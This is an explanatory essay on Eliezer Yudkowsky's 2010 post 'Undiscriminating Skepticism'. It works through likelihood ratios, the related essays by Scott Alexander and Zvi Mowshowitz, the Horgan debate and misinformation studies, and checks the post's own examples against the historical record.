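# Yudkowsky's "Undiscriminating Skepticism" and the blanket dismissal of unusual claims

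## What the 2010 post argues

*Undiscriminating Skepticism* (2010) is an essay about how much credit people deserve for rejecting strange beliefs. The skeptics it discusses are people who regularly debunk things like astrology in public, sometimes as a career. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and artificial intelligence researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted the essay on 14 March 2010 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and decision-making that he had started the year before. It drew more than 1,300 comments.

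### One list, two explanations

Yudkowsky opens the post by saying that he does not believe in UFOs, astrology, homeopathy (treatment with extremely diluted substances), creationism, explosives in the World Trade Center, haunted houses or perpetual motion machines. He thinks all of these beliefs are "visibly insane". Then he asks how much credit for general rationality he has earned from a reader who knows nothing else about him.

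Anyone skilled at weighing evidence would arrive at that list, but so would someone who mocks whatever sounds odd and has noticed that nobody in their moderately educated circle believes in astrology. Yudkowsky compares this second person to a creationist who, among fellow creationists, mocks evolution as the idea that apes give birth to human beings. The two may share the same habit and mock different ideas only because they have different friends.

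Yudkowsky calls a belief tribal if it is standard in a person's own social circle. Astrology is not a tribal belief among educated people, so they lose nothing by attacking it. An undiscriminating skeptic practices blanket dismissal, which means rejecting a claim because it sounds strange, without weighing the evidence. Such a skeptic rejects unusual claims at about the same rate whether they are true or false.

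Two ideas from probability make the argument more exact. The base rate is the share of claims of a given kind that turn out to be true. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* illustrates both with a drug test in a population where 3% of people use heroin. The test catches 95% of users and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, so a positive result is 9.5 times more probable for a user than for a non-user. Joe, picked at random, tests positive. Among 1,000 people from this population, about 29 of the 30 users would test positive, but so would 97 of the 970 non-users. The positive result therefore raises the chance that Joe uses heroin from 3% to only about 23%, so he is still probably not a user.

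In Yudkowsky's case, the list is evidence for the claim "this person reasons well". A good reasoner would almost certainly produce it, but so would a conformist in educated company. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the list barely moves the estimate from the base rate. The base rate does not help the skeptic either, since Yudkowsky takes conformity to be more common than good reasoning. The list does distinguish someone from people who believe in astrology, so it has some value as evidence in a mixed crowd, but almost none within the educated circle.

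### The God test and its replacement

According to Yudkowsky, asking people about God used to be a quick way to tell the two kinds of people apart. Some skeptics laughed at astrology but treated God's existence as worthy of serious debate, even though they said they disbelieved in God. Yudkowsky considers the evidence for God no better than the evidence for psychic powers, so he attributed the difference in tone to religion's prestige. A skeptic who treated God and psychic powers the same way without hesitating risked social disapproval, even among educated people.

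By 2010 the test had stopped working, because it depended on atheism being socially risky, and in many circles it no longer was. Critics of religion had deliberately worked to strip religion of its respectability, an effort Yudkowsky approved of, and many people now dismissed God along with astrology. An outspoken atheist might be a skilled rationalist or might be "someone who reads Reddit".

The test could also fail an honest skeptic, who might sincerely think that the philosophical arguments for God are better than the arguments for horoscopes. Any test built on a particular belief requires the tester to be right about that belief. Yudkowsky admits that this applies to his own favorite examples, on which readers may not trust him, and he declines to name a new litmus test.

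Yudkowsky proposes a more general test. Before crediting someone as a smart, rational skeptic, he would ask them to defend a belief that most of their circle rejects, or to reject one that most of their circle holds. Atheism doesn't qualify if all the skeptic's friends are atheists, however unpopular it is nationally. He respects the psychologist Robyn Dawes for attacking psychotherapy at a time when educated people still believed in it.

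This is harder to apply than it looks because people belong to several circles. An opinion that sounds brave at a university may be routine on an internet forum where the same person spends every evening. Readers also want to know whether a person dissents in the right places, which the request doesn't measure. Dissent shows that a person isn't simply copying the neighbors, but a contrarian who picks unpopular opinions at random will also have plenty to defend. The post has a stricter standard for judging where a person dissents.

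### The formal condition

Yudkowsky states that standard as an inequality between two probabilities. Slightly shortened, it reads:

P(mockery | false, non-tribal) > P(mockery | true, non-tribal)

Among beliefs that the skeptic's circle does not hold, the skeptic must be more likely to mock the false ones than the true ones. This means the likelihood ratio, the probability of mockery if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, must be below 1. A skeptic who mocks 90% of false strange claims and 89% of true ones meets this condition, but the ratio is so close to 1 that the mockery is of no practical use.

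The test needs the words "non-tribal" on both sides because without them an undiscriminating skeptic could pass. Educated people accept many truths and reject many falsehoods, so someone who mocks whatever they reject will mock more falsehoods than truths. But a reader can find out what educated people reject without the skeptic. Restricting the comparison to claims that already sound strange isolates what the skeptic adds.

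Someone who dismisses every strange claim can also have an excellent record. If 95 of every 100 such claims are false, a person who mocks all 100 is right 95 times. That success comes entirely from the base rate, and it doesn't help readers identify the five claims that are true.

The post's example is Project Blue Book, the US Air Force's investigation of UFO reports. Yudkowsky recalls that it dismissed a sighting of an experimental aircraft as the planet Venus. He agrees with the investigators that the UFOs weren't alien visitors. But if they would have written "Venus" regardless of what was in the sky, their reports add nothing to the case against aliens.

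### Why it matters, and what does not follow

Yudkowsky argues that unfair dismissals matter even if nearly all strange claims are false, because everything now settled was once at the frontier of knowledge, and future science will contain at least some things that sound weird today. Experiments will eventually establish them, but before that happens "the testers will need funding", and somebody has to decide that a strange idea deserves the money. If everyone dismissed every strange idea, nobody would fund the tests and science would stop advancing. On this view, a skeptic who rejects an unusual idea is making a positive claim about where knowledge should not expand, and such claims are hard to make well.

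This argument seems right if everyone dismisses unusual claims wholesale, but it is weaker against any single skeptic, since science can survive a good deal of scoffing as long as the people who award grants ignore it. Yudkowsky also worries that a skeptic can become famous by debunking easy targets and then use that prestige against a new idea that deserves a hearing. Audiences who saw the skeptic be right about astrology will assume the same skill is at work. This problem can arise even if not everyone is a blanket dismisser.

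The post then gives some warning signs of automatic mockery and ends with a caveat. Bad skepticism can occur whether the belief under attack is right or wrong, so exposing it does not support the belief. If a skeptic's mockery has a likelihood ratio of 1, readers should ignore it and judge the claim on the other evidence. Homeopathy remains very improbable on that evidence, even if a homeopath shows that a critic never read a single trial.

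### Alexander on what easy debunking teaches

In 2014 Scott Alexander, another LessWrong contributor, made a related complaint in *The Cowpox of Doubt*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex. *The Cowpox of Doubt* is about how debunking affects the people who enjoy it, whereas Yudkowsky had asked what an audience should conclude about the debunker.

Alexander's main example is homeopathy, which he agrees is false. People confidently say that no study has ever found it effective, but he replies that dozens have. They then say that those studies weren't double-blind, though many were large, double-blind, randomized trials, or that the journals were disreputable, though one was The Lancet. They never checked any of these claims. Alexander grants that checking would be a waste of time, since homeopathy doesn't work and someone who demands an open mind about it is probably selling it. But he fears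 that people who rehearse such cases a hundred times will be just as lazy about their own side's research, and just as suspicious of anyone urging care, in disputes where that approach fails.

The title refers to inoculation with cowpox, a mild disease that protects against smallpox. Psychologists have found that people who hear weak arguments against a view become resistant to strong ones. Alexander suggests that theories about moon hoaxes and lizard people inoculate the public against doubt, because every easy debunking confirms what you and your friends already thought. But he says that trusting one's doctor and climate scientists is usually wise, and he doesn't expect reading about lizard people to harm anyone's judgment of dispassionate debates in cosmology.

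The commenter Ken Arromdee objected that in ordinary speech "no evidence" means "no good evidence". He added that if many doctors endorsed homeopathy, homeopaths would constantly quote the figure, so their not doing so suggests that few doctors endorse it. Alexander answered that "good study" too easily comes to mean "study with the right answer". Arromdee's second point still holds, because a person can reason soundly from what they would have expected to hear, without reading the research. Some of what Alexander calls sloppiness may be this kind of reasoning.

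Alexander offered no data, but psychologists have since measured something close to his worry. Their experiments distinguish the ability to tell true from false (discrimination) from the tendency to call everything false (response bias). Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, studied a popular online game that teaches players the tricks of misinformation. An earlier re-analysis by two of them had found that, in all but two cases, the game made players more distrustful of headlines in general without improving their discrimination. The new study followed up one of the exceptions with 150 Indian participants and found no significant change in either measure. But *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that this kind of training lowered belief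 in false information and raised belief in real information, whereas general distrust alone would have lowered both.

The mix of examples may explain part of the disagreement. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which repeated training made people call more images fake, probably because the training included no real ones. In the 2025 study, people who received brief tips instead improved without becoming more suspicious of authentic images. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), participants saw 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones. They became substantially better at telling the two apart, and their tendency to answer "fake" did not change significantly. Judging pictures is very different from judging medical theories, but these results suggest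 a narrower version of Alexander's complaint, that the danger comes from practicing only on falsehoods.

### Horgan and the skeptics

The best-known public quarrel over easy targets began in May 2016, when the science journalist John Horgan addressed the Northeast Conference on Science and Skepticism in New York. In *Dear "Skeptics," Bash Homeopathy and Bigfoot Less, Mammograms and War More*, he told the audience that they spent their energy on "soft targets" such as ghosts, astrology and Bigfoot, whose believers are outside their tribe and ignore them. He said they neglected "hard targets", by which he meant dubious claims from major scientists and institutions. His examples included string theory, psychiatric drugs, the idea that war is innate, and cancer screening. He said that up to 33 women receive unnecessary treatment for each one whose life a mammogram extends.

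Horgan's advice covers about half of Yudkowsky's test. He wants skeptics to reject things their own circle believes, but apart from the hope that humanity can end war, he doesn't ask them to accept anything that sounds odd. He himself dismisses the Singularity as "an apocalyptic cult", describing it as the idea that people will soon upload their minds into computers. A skeptic who followed his advice exactly could still be undiscriminating and would just reject more claims.

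The replies came within days. Steven Novella, a physician and podcast host who had helped invite Horgan, answered in *John Horgan is "Skeptical of Skeptics"* (2016) that skeptics already covered the hard subjects, and pointed to almost 40 articles on overdiagnosis on a single medical site. He also defended the easy cases as teaching that prepares audiences for harder ones, the opposite of what Alexander had predicted. David Gorski, a breast-cancer surgeon, conceded in *John Horgan is "skeptical of skeptics"* (2016) that Horgan had "a germ of a good point", but gave examples of skeptics criticizing their own side, as when they corrected the magician James Randi, a hero of the movement, for repeating talking points against human-caused climate change in 2009. Gorski had also co-written a skeptical article on mammography for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. By Yudkowsky's standard, work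 like this is better evidence of discriminating skepticism than any number of attacks on homeopathy.

In *Bigfoot Versus the Quest for World Peace?* (2016), Daniel Loxton, an editor at the Skeptics Society, defended the usefulness of skeptical work on fringe claims. He argued that it is a neglected specialty, and that telling skeptics to work on something more important is like telling firefighters to solve murders. In a 2012 survey, 29% of Americans thought Bigfoot was definitely or probably real, while Loxton knew of perhaps a dozen people who had done serious skeptical work on it. Yudkowsky would probably disagree with little of this. In his post, he calls Richard Dawkins's television attack on astrology "good and necessary work" and objects only to the credit for general good judgment that people give afterwards.

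In *My Response to Responses to My Critique of "Skepticism"*, Horgan reported that several skeptics had told him their movement was more diverse than he had implied, and he conceded that he could have called the talk "Stuff You Care about Versus Stuff I Care About". He still held that Novella and Gorski were less critical of mainstream medicine than of its rivals. The statistician Andrew Gelman had sorted skeptics' targets into eleven kinds on his blog, where a commenter asked whether Horgan had ever measured what share of skeptics' output is about Bigfoot. Horgan had offered no such figure, and Novella's 40 articles don't provide one either, because there is no total to compare them with.

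## How to test a skeptic, with numbers

Yudkowsky never wrote his advice out as a checklist, but a reader can apply it in five steps.

1. Set aside the cheap targets, meaning every belief that the skeptic's own circle already rejects. For an educated skeptic this removes astrology, homeopathy and creationism, which may be most of what they have published.
2. Work out which circle that is. One commenter on *Undiscriminating Skepticism* warned that some groups treat a taboo opinion as proof of rationality, so a tester needs to know whose approval matters most to the person. It also helps to notice where they speak up. Another commenter was suspicious of atheists who mock religion only on atheist forums, and thought better of those who talk to believers.
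3. Find a case where the skeptic broke with that circle, and check the date. Yudkowsky credits the physicist Richard Feynman, like Dawes, with disrespecting psychotherapists while educated people still took them seriously.
4. See whether they argue before they mock. Yudkowsky has no objection to mockery if the factual case comes first.
5. Check for the post's other warning signs.

One of those signs is that the skeptic talks about cults and wishful thinkers when a surprising number of the believers are physicists. Yudkowsky takes off extra points if the skeptic adds that physicists are easily seduced by science fiction. He says physicists can be gullible, but a skeptic should have to show this rather than assume it.

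Another bad sign is a skeptic citing evidence that we would expect to see whether or not the belief is true. Strange UFO cults would exist even if aliens were visiting, so their existence is almost no evidence against visits. Demanding evidence that nobody could have yet is a case of the same mistake. Yudkowsky himself doubts the visits because aliens would have to cross interstellar space, hide every trace of themselves and then fly over military bases with their lights on. He also distrusts skeptics who open with the harm a belief does, for example that UFO cults beat and starve their members. That harm may be worth reporting, but only after the skeptic has shown that the belief is false.

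Yudkowsky calls these signs untrustworthy. They describe a single piece of writing, and someone who has already rebutted a claim ten times may well open the next article with a joke. The physicist sign seems the weakest, since the ideas he says it picks out (strong AI, molecular nanotechnology, cryonics and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics) are all ones he favors. Evidence that a skeptic has really broken with their own circle is better than any of these signs.

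### Asking which belief is less absurd

A commenter suggested testing skeptics in conversation by asking them which of two beliefs they reject, such as astrology and UFOs, is more likely to be true. People who reject both to fit in tend to get flustered, call both stupid or suspect a trick. Someone who has thought about it might say that alien visitors would at least fit what we know about the universe.

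Another commenter said they would refuse to answer. They found it absurdly human-centered to imagine aliens arriving in ships the size of our vehicles, and thought alien visits and astrology were both far less likely than winning the lottery. They compared the question to asking whether France or Spain is more certainly a European country. They also believed that practice in finding excuses for bad theories makes people reason worse. Others replied that the difference is large, because alien visits would require little new science, while astrology, if true, would mean that nearly everything we know is wrong.

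The objector failed the test as stated but gave specific reasons, which a conformist would struggle to do. Judging the reasons therefore seems better than judging the choice. The commenter who proposed the test had already conceded that a good reasoner might refuse to waste time on it.

The thread has a similar test for people on the majority side. Someone who accepts human-caused climate change has to explain how a skeptic could agree that carbon dioxide warms the planet, other things being equal, and still be a skeptic. The answer is that other things might not be equal, since clouds or other feedbacks could offset the warming. A person who can't give this answer may hold the right view without knowing what the dispute is about.

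### A thousand unusual claims

In this invented example, 1,000 unusual claims are in circulation and 10 of them are true. Ann rejects all 1,000. Ben rejects 98% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 990 | about 20 of 990 |
| Correct verdicts | 99% | 97.8% |
| Chance that a rejected claim is true | 1% | about 0.2% |
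| Chance that an accepted claim is true | (accepts none) | about 29% |

Ann is right more often, but her rejection leaves the probability of every claim at 1%, where it started. Ben's rejection has a likelihood ratio of 20/98, or about 0.2, so it cuts the odds that a claim is true by a factor of about five. His acceptance is 40 times more probable for a true claim than for a false one, but most of the claims he accepts are still false, as with the positive drug tests.

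Whether to act on Ben's verdicts depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Someone who follows Ann misses 10 truths, while someone who follows Ben misses 2 and accepts about 20 falsehoods. Following Ben therefore gains 8 truths but adds about 20 falsehoods, which is worthwhile if missing a truth is more than about 2.5 times as bad as accepting a falsehood. That condition is easy to meet when accepting a claim only means paying for a small trial, and much harder to meet when it means giving up a treatment that works. If the ratio is lower than 2.5, rejecting every claim is better, and the reader can do that without Ann's verdicts.

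Ben is also less useful when fewer claims are true. If only 1 of the 1,000 claims were true and his error rates stayed the same, a claim he accepted would have only about a 4% chance of being true. Rejecting a true claim would then have to be about 25 times as bad as accepting a false one for Ben to do better than someone who rejects everything.

An ordinary track record barely distinguishes Ann from Ben, because after 100 such claims Ann would have made about one mistake and Ben about two. A better test is to take strange claims that turned out to be true and look up what the skeptic said before anyone knew, then do the same with false ones, in case the skeptic accepts everything. Few skeptics will have judged enough true claims for a reliable count, so a tester needs indirect signs like the five steps.

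### When missing evidence counts

In 2010 some skeptics classed artificial intelligence with homeopathy because nobody had demonstrated either. Yudkowsky replied that homeopathy conflicts with known physics, whereas nothing known about neurons suggests that a thinking machine is impossible. He added that the missing evidence means something different in each case, and this difference is easy to put into numbers.

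Both claims start at 50%, to isolate the effect of the missing evidence. If homeopathy worked, good double-blind trials should have shown a dependable effect by now. They haven't, although some trials have come out positive, as Alexander pointed out. We can put the chance of still lacking a dependable effect at 5% if homeopathy works and 95% if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.05, and the probability that homeopathy works falls from 50% to 5%.

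Suppose there was a 95% chance that nobody would have built a thinking machine by 2010 even if such machines were possible, and a 100% chance if they were impossible. The likelihood ratio is 0.95, so the probability that they are possible falls only from 50% to about 49%. Starting probabilities that reflect the physics, say 1% for homeopathy and 90% for thinking machines, would fall to about 0.05% and 89.5%.

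A critic could reasonably attack the 95%. Someone who had given even odds of a thinking machine by 2010 should have used a ratio of 0.5, which would lower the claim's probability from 50% to 33%. So the disagreement is about how soon the evidence should have appeared. When a skeptic complains that nobody has ever demonstrated something, it helps to ask who would have demonstrated it by now if it were true, and how.

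### The case for rejecting everything

A serious defense of blanket dismissal is that checking claims takes a lot of time and often fails. At ten hours per claim, checking all 1,000 would take about five working years and turn up at most ten true ones, which the person checking might be unable to recognize.

Alexander describes that problem in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an older essay that he reposted in 2019. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's work of pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos* and thought it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after he read other crackpots, who were just as convincing but contradicted each other. For example, Noah's flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit.

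He concluded that false arguments about ancient history sound as good to him as true ones. A convincing argument therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change his view. Since he doesn't want to spend thirty years learning Near Eastern history, he trusts the professors. If someone shows him a brilliant argument against them, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind. He thinks most people should treat most strange arguments this way, because otherwise any politician or con man could talk them into anything.

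Alexander himself applies the policy mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is glad that some people never adopt it, since only they can discover that something basic is wrong. He notes that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird, so the policy would protect astrology there.

Ignoring a claim is therefore often sensible. But someone who ignores a claim hasn't examined it, so they can't tell others whether it is true. It becomes a problem when people ignore claims and then speak publicly about them as experts.

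### A rule that is almost always right

Alexander took up that problem in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022). In it, a security guard ignores every noise because he assumes it is the wind. He is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it would be right just as often. A skeptic in the same essay used to research each strange claim before insulting the people who believed it, but after a hundred cases she stopped doing the research. She was the first to condemn hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin as Covid treatments, and by Alexander's account she was right about both, but she condemned fluvoxamine just as viciously and was wrong.

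Alexander worries that such experts create false confidence. A person who is 99.9% sure that something won't happen may hear several experts agree and become 99.999% sure. If the experts all used the same rule as the listener, that confidence should have stayed at 99.9%.

If three skeptics as good as Ben independently rejected a claim, its chance of being true would fall from 1% to less than 0.01%, but if three people like Ann rejected it, the chance would still be 1%. A reader who mistook three skeptics like Ann for three like Ben would underestimate the claim's chance of being true by a factor of more than 100.

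He also has a theory of how people like Ann get promoted. In his story, a queen asks her vulcanologists whether the local volcano is about to erupt. She punishes the honest ones for their occasional false alarms and promotes the ones who always say no. When the volcano does erupt centuries later, none of the advisers are watching it. Anyone who ranked Ann and Ben by accuracy would make the same mistake as the queen.

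The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Rock is Strong* that rules this accurate are rarely so simple to follow. To be wrong about fluvoxamine and still be 99.9% accurate, the skeptic would need to have written a thousand columns, which would take about ten years at two a week. A rule against perpetual motion machines never fails, because they are physically impossible. Nothing in physics stops a drug from working against Covid, and for claims of that kind Mowshowitz isn't sure she would reach even 90%. Someone has to decide which claims are hopeless, and that takes skill. This is a fair point, but a skeptic who decides well is no longer dismissing all unusual claims alike, and she will reject fewer of the true ones.

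Mowshowitz also points out that James Randi became a leading skeptic by being very good at working out exactly how and why things weren't real, not by repeating that psychics are fake. Yudkowsky's inequality doesn't measure this skill, since it uses only verdicts. The audience can check a debunker's explanation of how a trick works even if the debunker rejects every psychic.

Mowshowitz mostly blames the listener for false confidence. He thinks anyone who knows a 99.9% accurate rule should assume the experts know it too, and should barely change their estimate when the experts agree with it. If the rule were only 90% accurate, he would change his estimate more, because the experts are at least confirming that the case belongs in the category.

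He adds that false alarms do considerable harm. Alexander's essay includes a weatherman in a port town who never predicts hurricanes and is eventually wrong, with disastrous results. Mowshowitz suggests that if the other forecasters' warnings came true only 2% of the time, the town was right to keep its ships sailing. He accepts that the calculation is very different if the disaster could kill everyone, and gives an engineered plague and unsafe artificial general intelligence as examples. Both men's stories, like the choice between Ann and Ben, therefore depend on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm.

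### Measuring discernment and distrust

Psychologists can measure the difference between Ann and Ben by showing volunteers both true and false items. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled results from 67 papers, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news (a gap of 1.12 standard deviations). They also erred somewhat more by doubting true news than by believing false news (a gap of 0.32 standard deviations).

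Pfänder and Altay explain the two measures with an example. One group accepts 50% of true stories and 20% of false ones, and another accepts 80% and 50%. The gap is 30 percentage points in both groups, but the stricter group is 2.5 times as likely to accept a true story as a false one, compared with 1.6 times for the more trusting group. Rejections are more informative from the trusting group, with a likelihood ratio of 0.4, compared with about 0.63 for the strict group. By the same arithmetic, a reader may learn more from what a harsh skeptic accepts than from what the skeptic rejects.

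The meta-analysis also found a pattern like Yudkowsky's tribal beliefs. People were more suspicious of news that went against their politics, whether it was true or false, but they could tell true from false about as well as they could with news that fit their politics. The general lean toward doubt may depend on the material, though. Most of the studies took their false stories from fact-checking sites. In three papers that used headlines collected as they came out, people were worse at telling true from false and leaned toward believing too much.

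Fact-checks and media literacy tips can also make people more distrustful in general. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, and then rated three true and two false statements on a four-point scale. A control group saw none of these interventions.

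In the United States, fact-checks that focused on who had made a false claim lowered belief in the false statements by about 0.35 points and raised doubt about the true ones by about 0.11, so they improved discernment. Tips on spotting biased news had no significant effect on belief in the false statements but raised doubt about the true ones by about 0.1. Only fact-checking improved discernment, and only in the United States. Hoes and colleagues found no significant effects in Hong Kong, and the American effects had disappeared a week later.

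Researchers disagree about whether games that teach the tricks of misinformation help people tell true news from false. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (2023), the reanalysis that Seabrooke's team followed up in India, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham examined five studies of two such games and mostly found more distrust without better discrimination. But Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* and found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination. The larger sample favors the games. However, the American Psychological Association warned in a 2025 consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, that any intervention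 may cause some general skepticism, though the studies' design may produce part of that effect.

The experiment closest to testing how people judge unusual claims used conspiracy theories, some of them plausible. In *True discernment or blind scepticism*, O'Mahony, Murphy and Linehan (2024) compared four interventions in two studies with 1,766 participants. Teaching people to resist conspiracy theories made them less susceptible to implausible ones but no better at judging plausible ones. The only intervention that improved judgment of both kinds reminded people not to reject an idea just because someone had labelled it a conspiracy. The effects were small to moderate, and the participants weren't professional debunkers.

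## Do the post's own examples hold up?

In *Undiscriminating Skepticism*, Yudkowsky gives bad marks for skepticism to Project Blue Book, the writer Michael Shermer, and the magicians Penn and Teller, and good marks to Richard Dawkins and Robyn Dawes. He cites no sources for these judgments, and some need correcting.

### Project Blue Book

Yudkowsky introduces his story about the aircraft and Venus with "If I recall correctly". The closest historical match is the death of Captain Thomas Mantell, a National Guard pilot, on 7 January 1948. Mantell chased a large object over Kentucky, climbed too high without an oxygen mask, blacked out and crashed. The Air Force quickly told reporters that he had been chasing Venus. The object was probably a Skyhook, a secret military research balloon about 100 feet across, not an experimental aircraft. Blue Book didn't exist until 1952, so an earlier project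 called Sign handled the case.

Blue Book helped to correct the error. When its head reopened the file in 1952, the astronomer J. Allen Hynek told him that Venus had been in roughly the right part of the sky but was too faint to see easily in daylight. Two people had also looked at an object through telescopes that afternoon and seen a balloon. The launch record never turned up, so the balloon is the most likely explanation but not a confirmed one.

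The investigators of 1948 weren't automatic debunkers either. They were so sure Mantell had chased a spaceship that they didn't ask about secret balloon flights. When no evidence of a spaceship appeared, they settled on Venus as the explanation. Later that year, Project Sign's staff wrote a top-secret report concluding that UFOs came from other planets.

The U-2 spy plane is a better example for Yudkowsky's argument. According to *A Die-Hard Issue* (Haines, 1997), a history of the CIA's involvement with UFOs, pilots began reporting strange objects after U-2 test flights started in 1955. The Air Force's Blue Book investigators checked these reports with the CIA and could often match them to flights, but publicly they blamed ice crystals and temperature inversions. These public explanations were worthless as evidence because the Air Force had decided in advance to give a natural cause. Privately,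 though, the investigators were separating sightings that matched U-2 flights from those that didn't. CIA officials later estimated that spy planes accounted for more than half of all UFO reports from the late 1950s through the 1960s. Some skeptics reject that estimate because the dates and places in Blue Book's files don't match the flights.

Yudkowsky also concludes too much from one mistake when he gives Blue Book's other reports no weight. Confusing a balloon with a planet doesn't show that the investigators would have missed a spaceship. According to Haines, the Air Force left 4% of sightings unexplained in 1956. Suppose it would have found an ordinary explanation for 96% of ordinary objects and 60% of alien craft (the second figure is invented). The likelihood ratio would be about 0.63, so an ordinary explanation would still cut the odds of an alien craft by more than a third. Universe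 Today's *Pentagon Report Rules Out UFO Cover-Up, But the Debate Goes On* describes how the Pentagon's current UFO office also reviewed decades of alleged alien visits and called the claims false or misconstrued.

### Shermer, Penn and Teller

Yudkowsky says Shermer "blew it" by mocking molecular nanotechnology, which means building things atom by atom with tiny machines. Shermer's Scientific American column *Nano Nonsense & Cryonics* (2001) mainly attacked cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He compared a frozen brain to strawberries that turn to mush when thawed. Cryonicists hoped that nanotechnology would repair the damage. Shermer called three of their leading writers the "trinity" of a sect.

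This is close to the mockery Yudkowsky complains about, but Shermer did not reject cryonics outright. He put it in the "borderlands" of science, among claims that have passed no tests but have some basis in reality, and called its success "exceptionally unlikely" but not impossible. In the 2001 mailing-list thread *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, the economist Robin Hanson summarized the column as arguing that cryonics sounds too good to be true and so must be false. His summary omits Shermer's point about strawberries, which was at least a physical argument.

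Frozen strawberries weren't a very good comparison for a cryonically preserved brain. Ben Best, a supporter of cryonics, replied under Shermer's column that ice forms mainly outside the cells, which lose water, shrink and get crushed. He added that cryonics organizations use vitrification, in which protective chemicals prevent most of the ice from forming. Another commenter objected that correcting the mechanism doesn't show that a frozen brain is recoverable. That is true, but vitrification weakens the comparison because it is designed to prevent the damage Shermer described.

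Shermer's doubts about nanotechnology had expert support. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley asked when the tiny robots imagined by the engineer K. Eric Drexler would arrive, and answered "never", in an article from the same issue that Hal Finney (2001) excerpted for the mailing list. A quarter of a century later, nobody has built one. This hardly refutes a prediction that the work would take a century, but it counts heavily against predictions that it would be done by 2010.

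Nobody has revived a cryonics patient either, but neuroscientists take the underlying idea more seriously than Shermer's comparison to thawed strawberries suggests. In *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists. The median estimate was about a 40% chance that someone could, in principle, recover memories from a preserved brain. Kendziorra runs a cryonics company. The survey also asked about ideal preservation, which real patients may not get. A patient would also need the company to survive and future doctors to be able and willing to revive them.

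Shermer's low estimate for the whole chain is therefore defensible, and it may be close to those of cryonics supporters. Hanson, who has urged people to sign up, puts the chance of success at 6%. At the $120,000 that Shermer quoted for a full body, each expected revival would cost $2 million if the chance is 6%, and $120 million if it is 0.1%. People who agree that cryonics will probably fail can still disagree about whether it is worth buying.

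Yudkowsky's case against Penn and Teller is harder to judge. He objects to how their television series *Bullshit!* (89 episodes, 2003–2010) treated cryonics, but he doesn't quote any of it. He says his reasons are more or less those he gave for artificial intelligence. That comparison works for the lack of evidence, since nobody could have demonstrated a revival yet. It works less well for feasibility. Brains show that thinking machines are physically possible, but there is no example of anything recovering from what cryonics does to a human brain.

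### Dawkins and Dawes

Yudkowsky praises Dawkins for not making fun of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics when an interviewer asked about it. Many-worlds holds that every possible outcome of a quantum measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality. The main alternative is collapse, in which a measurement leaves only one outcome. Yudkowsky says Dawkins correctly noted that collapse pretty much has to be wrong.

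Physicists haven't settled this. Elizabeth Gibney's *Physicists disagree wildly on what quantum mechanics says about reality* (2025) reports the results of a survey by the journal Nature. Of the more than 1,100 researchers who replied, 36% favored the Copenhagen interpretation, the traditional textbook view, and 15% favored many-worlds. Dawkins was right not to laugh at an idea with that much support among researchers. He deserves less credit for rejecting collapse, because he is a biologist siding with a minority of physicists and may be wrong.

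The case of Dawes is stronger, but Yudkowsky misdescribes it. He credits Dawes with publicizing the "total lack of experimental evidence for nearly all schools of psychotherapy". In *House of Cards* (1994), Dawes accepted that psychotherapy helps people, but attacked the belief that therapists' training, credentials and experience make them more effective. The evidence that therapy helps included a 1977 analysis by Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass of about 375 studies, in which the average client ended up better off than 75% of untreated people. Later research supports this too. Cuijpers and colleagues (2023) pooled 409 trials of cognitive behavior therapy for depression and found a large advantage over control groups (0.79 standard deviations).

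Dawes also attacked the Rorschach test, in which psychologists interpret what people see in ink blots. Yudkowsky says hundreds of experiments had failed to find any evidence for it. That claim is now too strong. In *The validity of individual Rorschach variables* (2013), Mihura and colleagues reviewed 65 of the scores that psychologists calculate from the test. They found good support for some measures of disordered thinking and distorted perception, but little or none for many others. Several of the test's best-known critics later accepted the findings about disordered thinking.

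These corrections make Dawes a better example of a discriminating skeptic. He accepted that psychotherapy has benefits but rejected the expertise of its practitioners, whereas someone who dismissed psychotherapy wholesale would have denied both. He was also a psychologist criticizing his own profession.

Yudkowsky's inequality requires knowing how often a skeptic mocks strange claims that are true, and none of the five cases measures this. Nanotechnology, cryonics and many-worlds are still unresolved. At one point he sets a weaker standard, that a skeptic not mock a claim "worthy of debate". Applying it requires someone to judge which claims are worthy, and Yudkowsky makes that judgment himself in these examples.

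### Does the test reward agreement with Yudkowsky?

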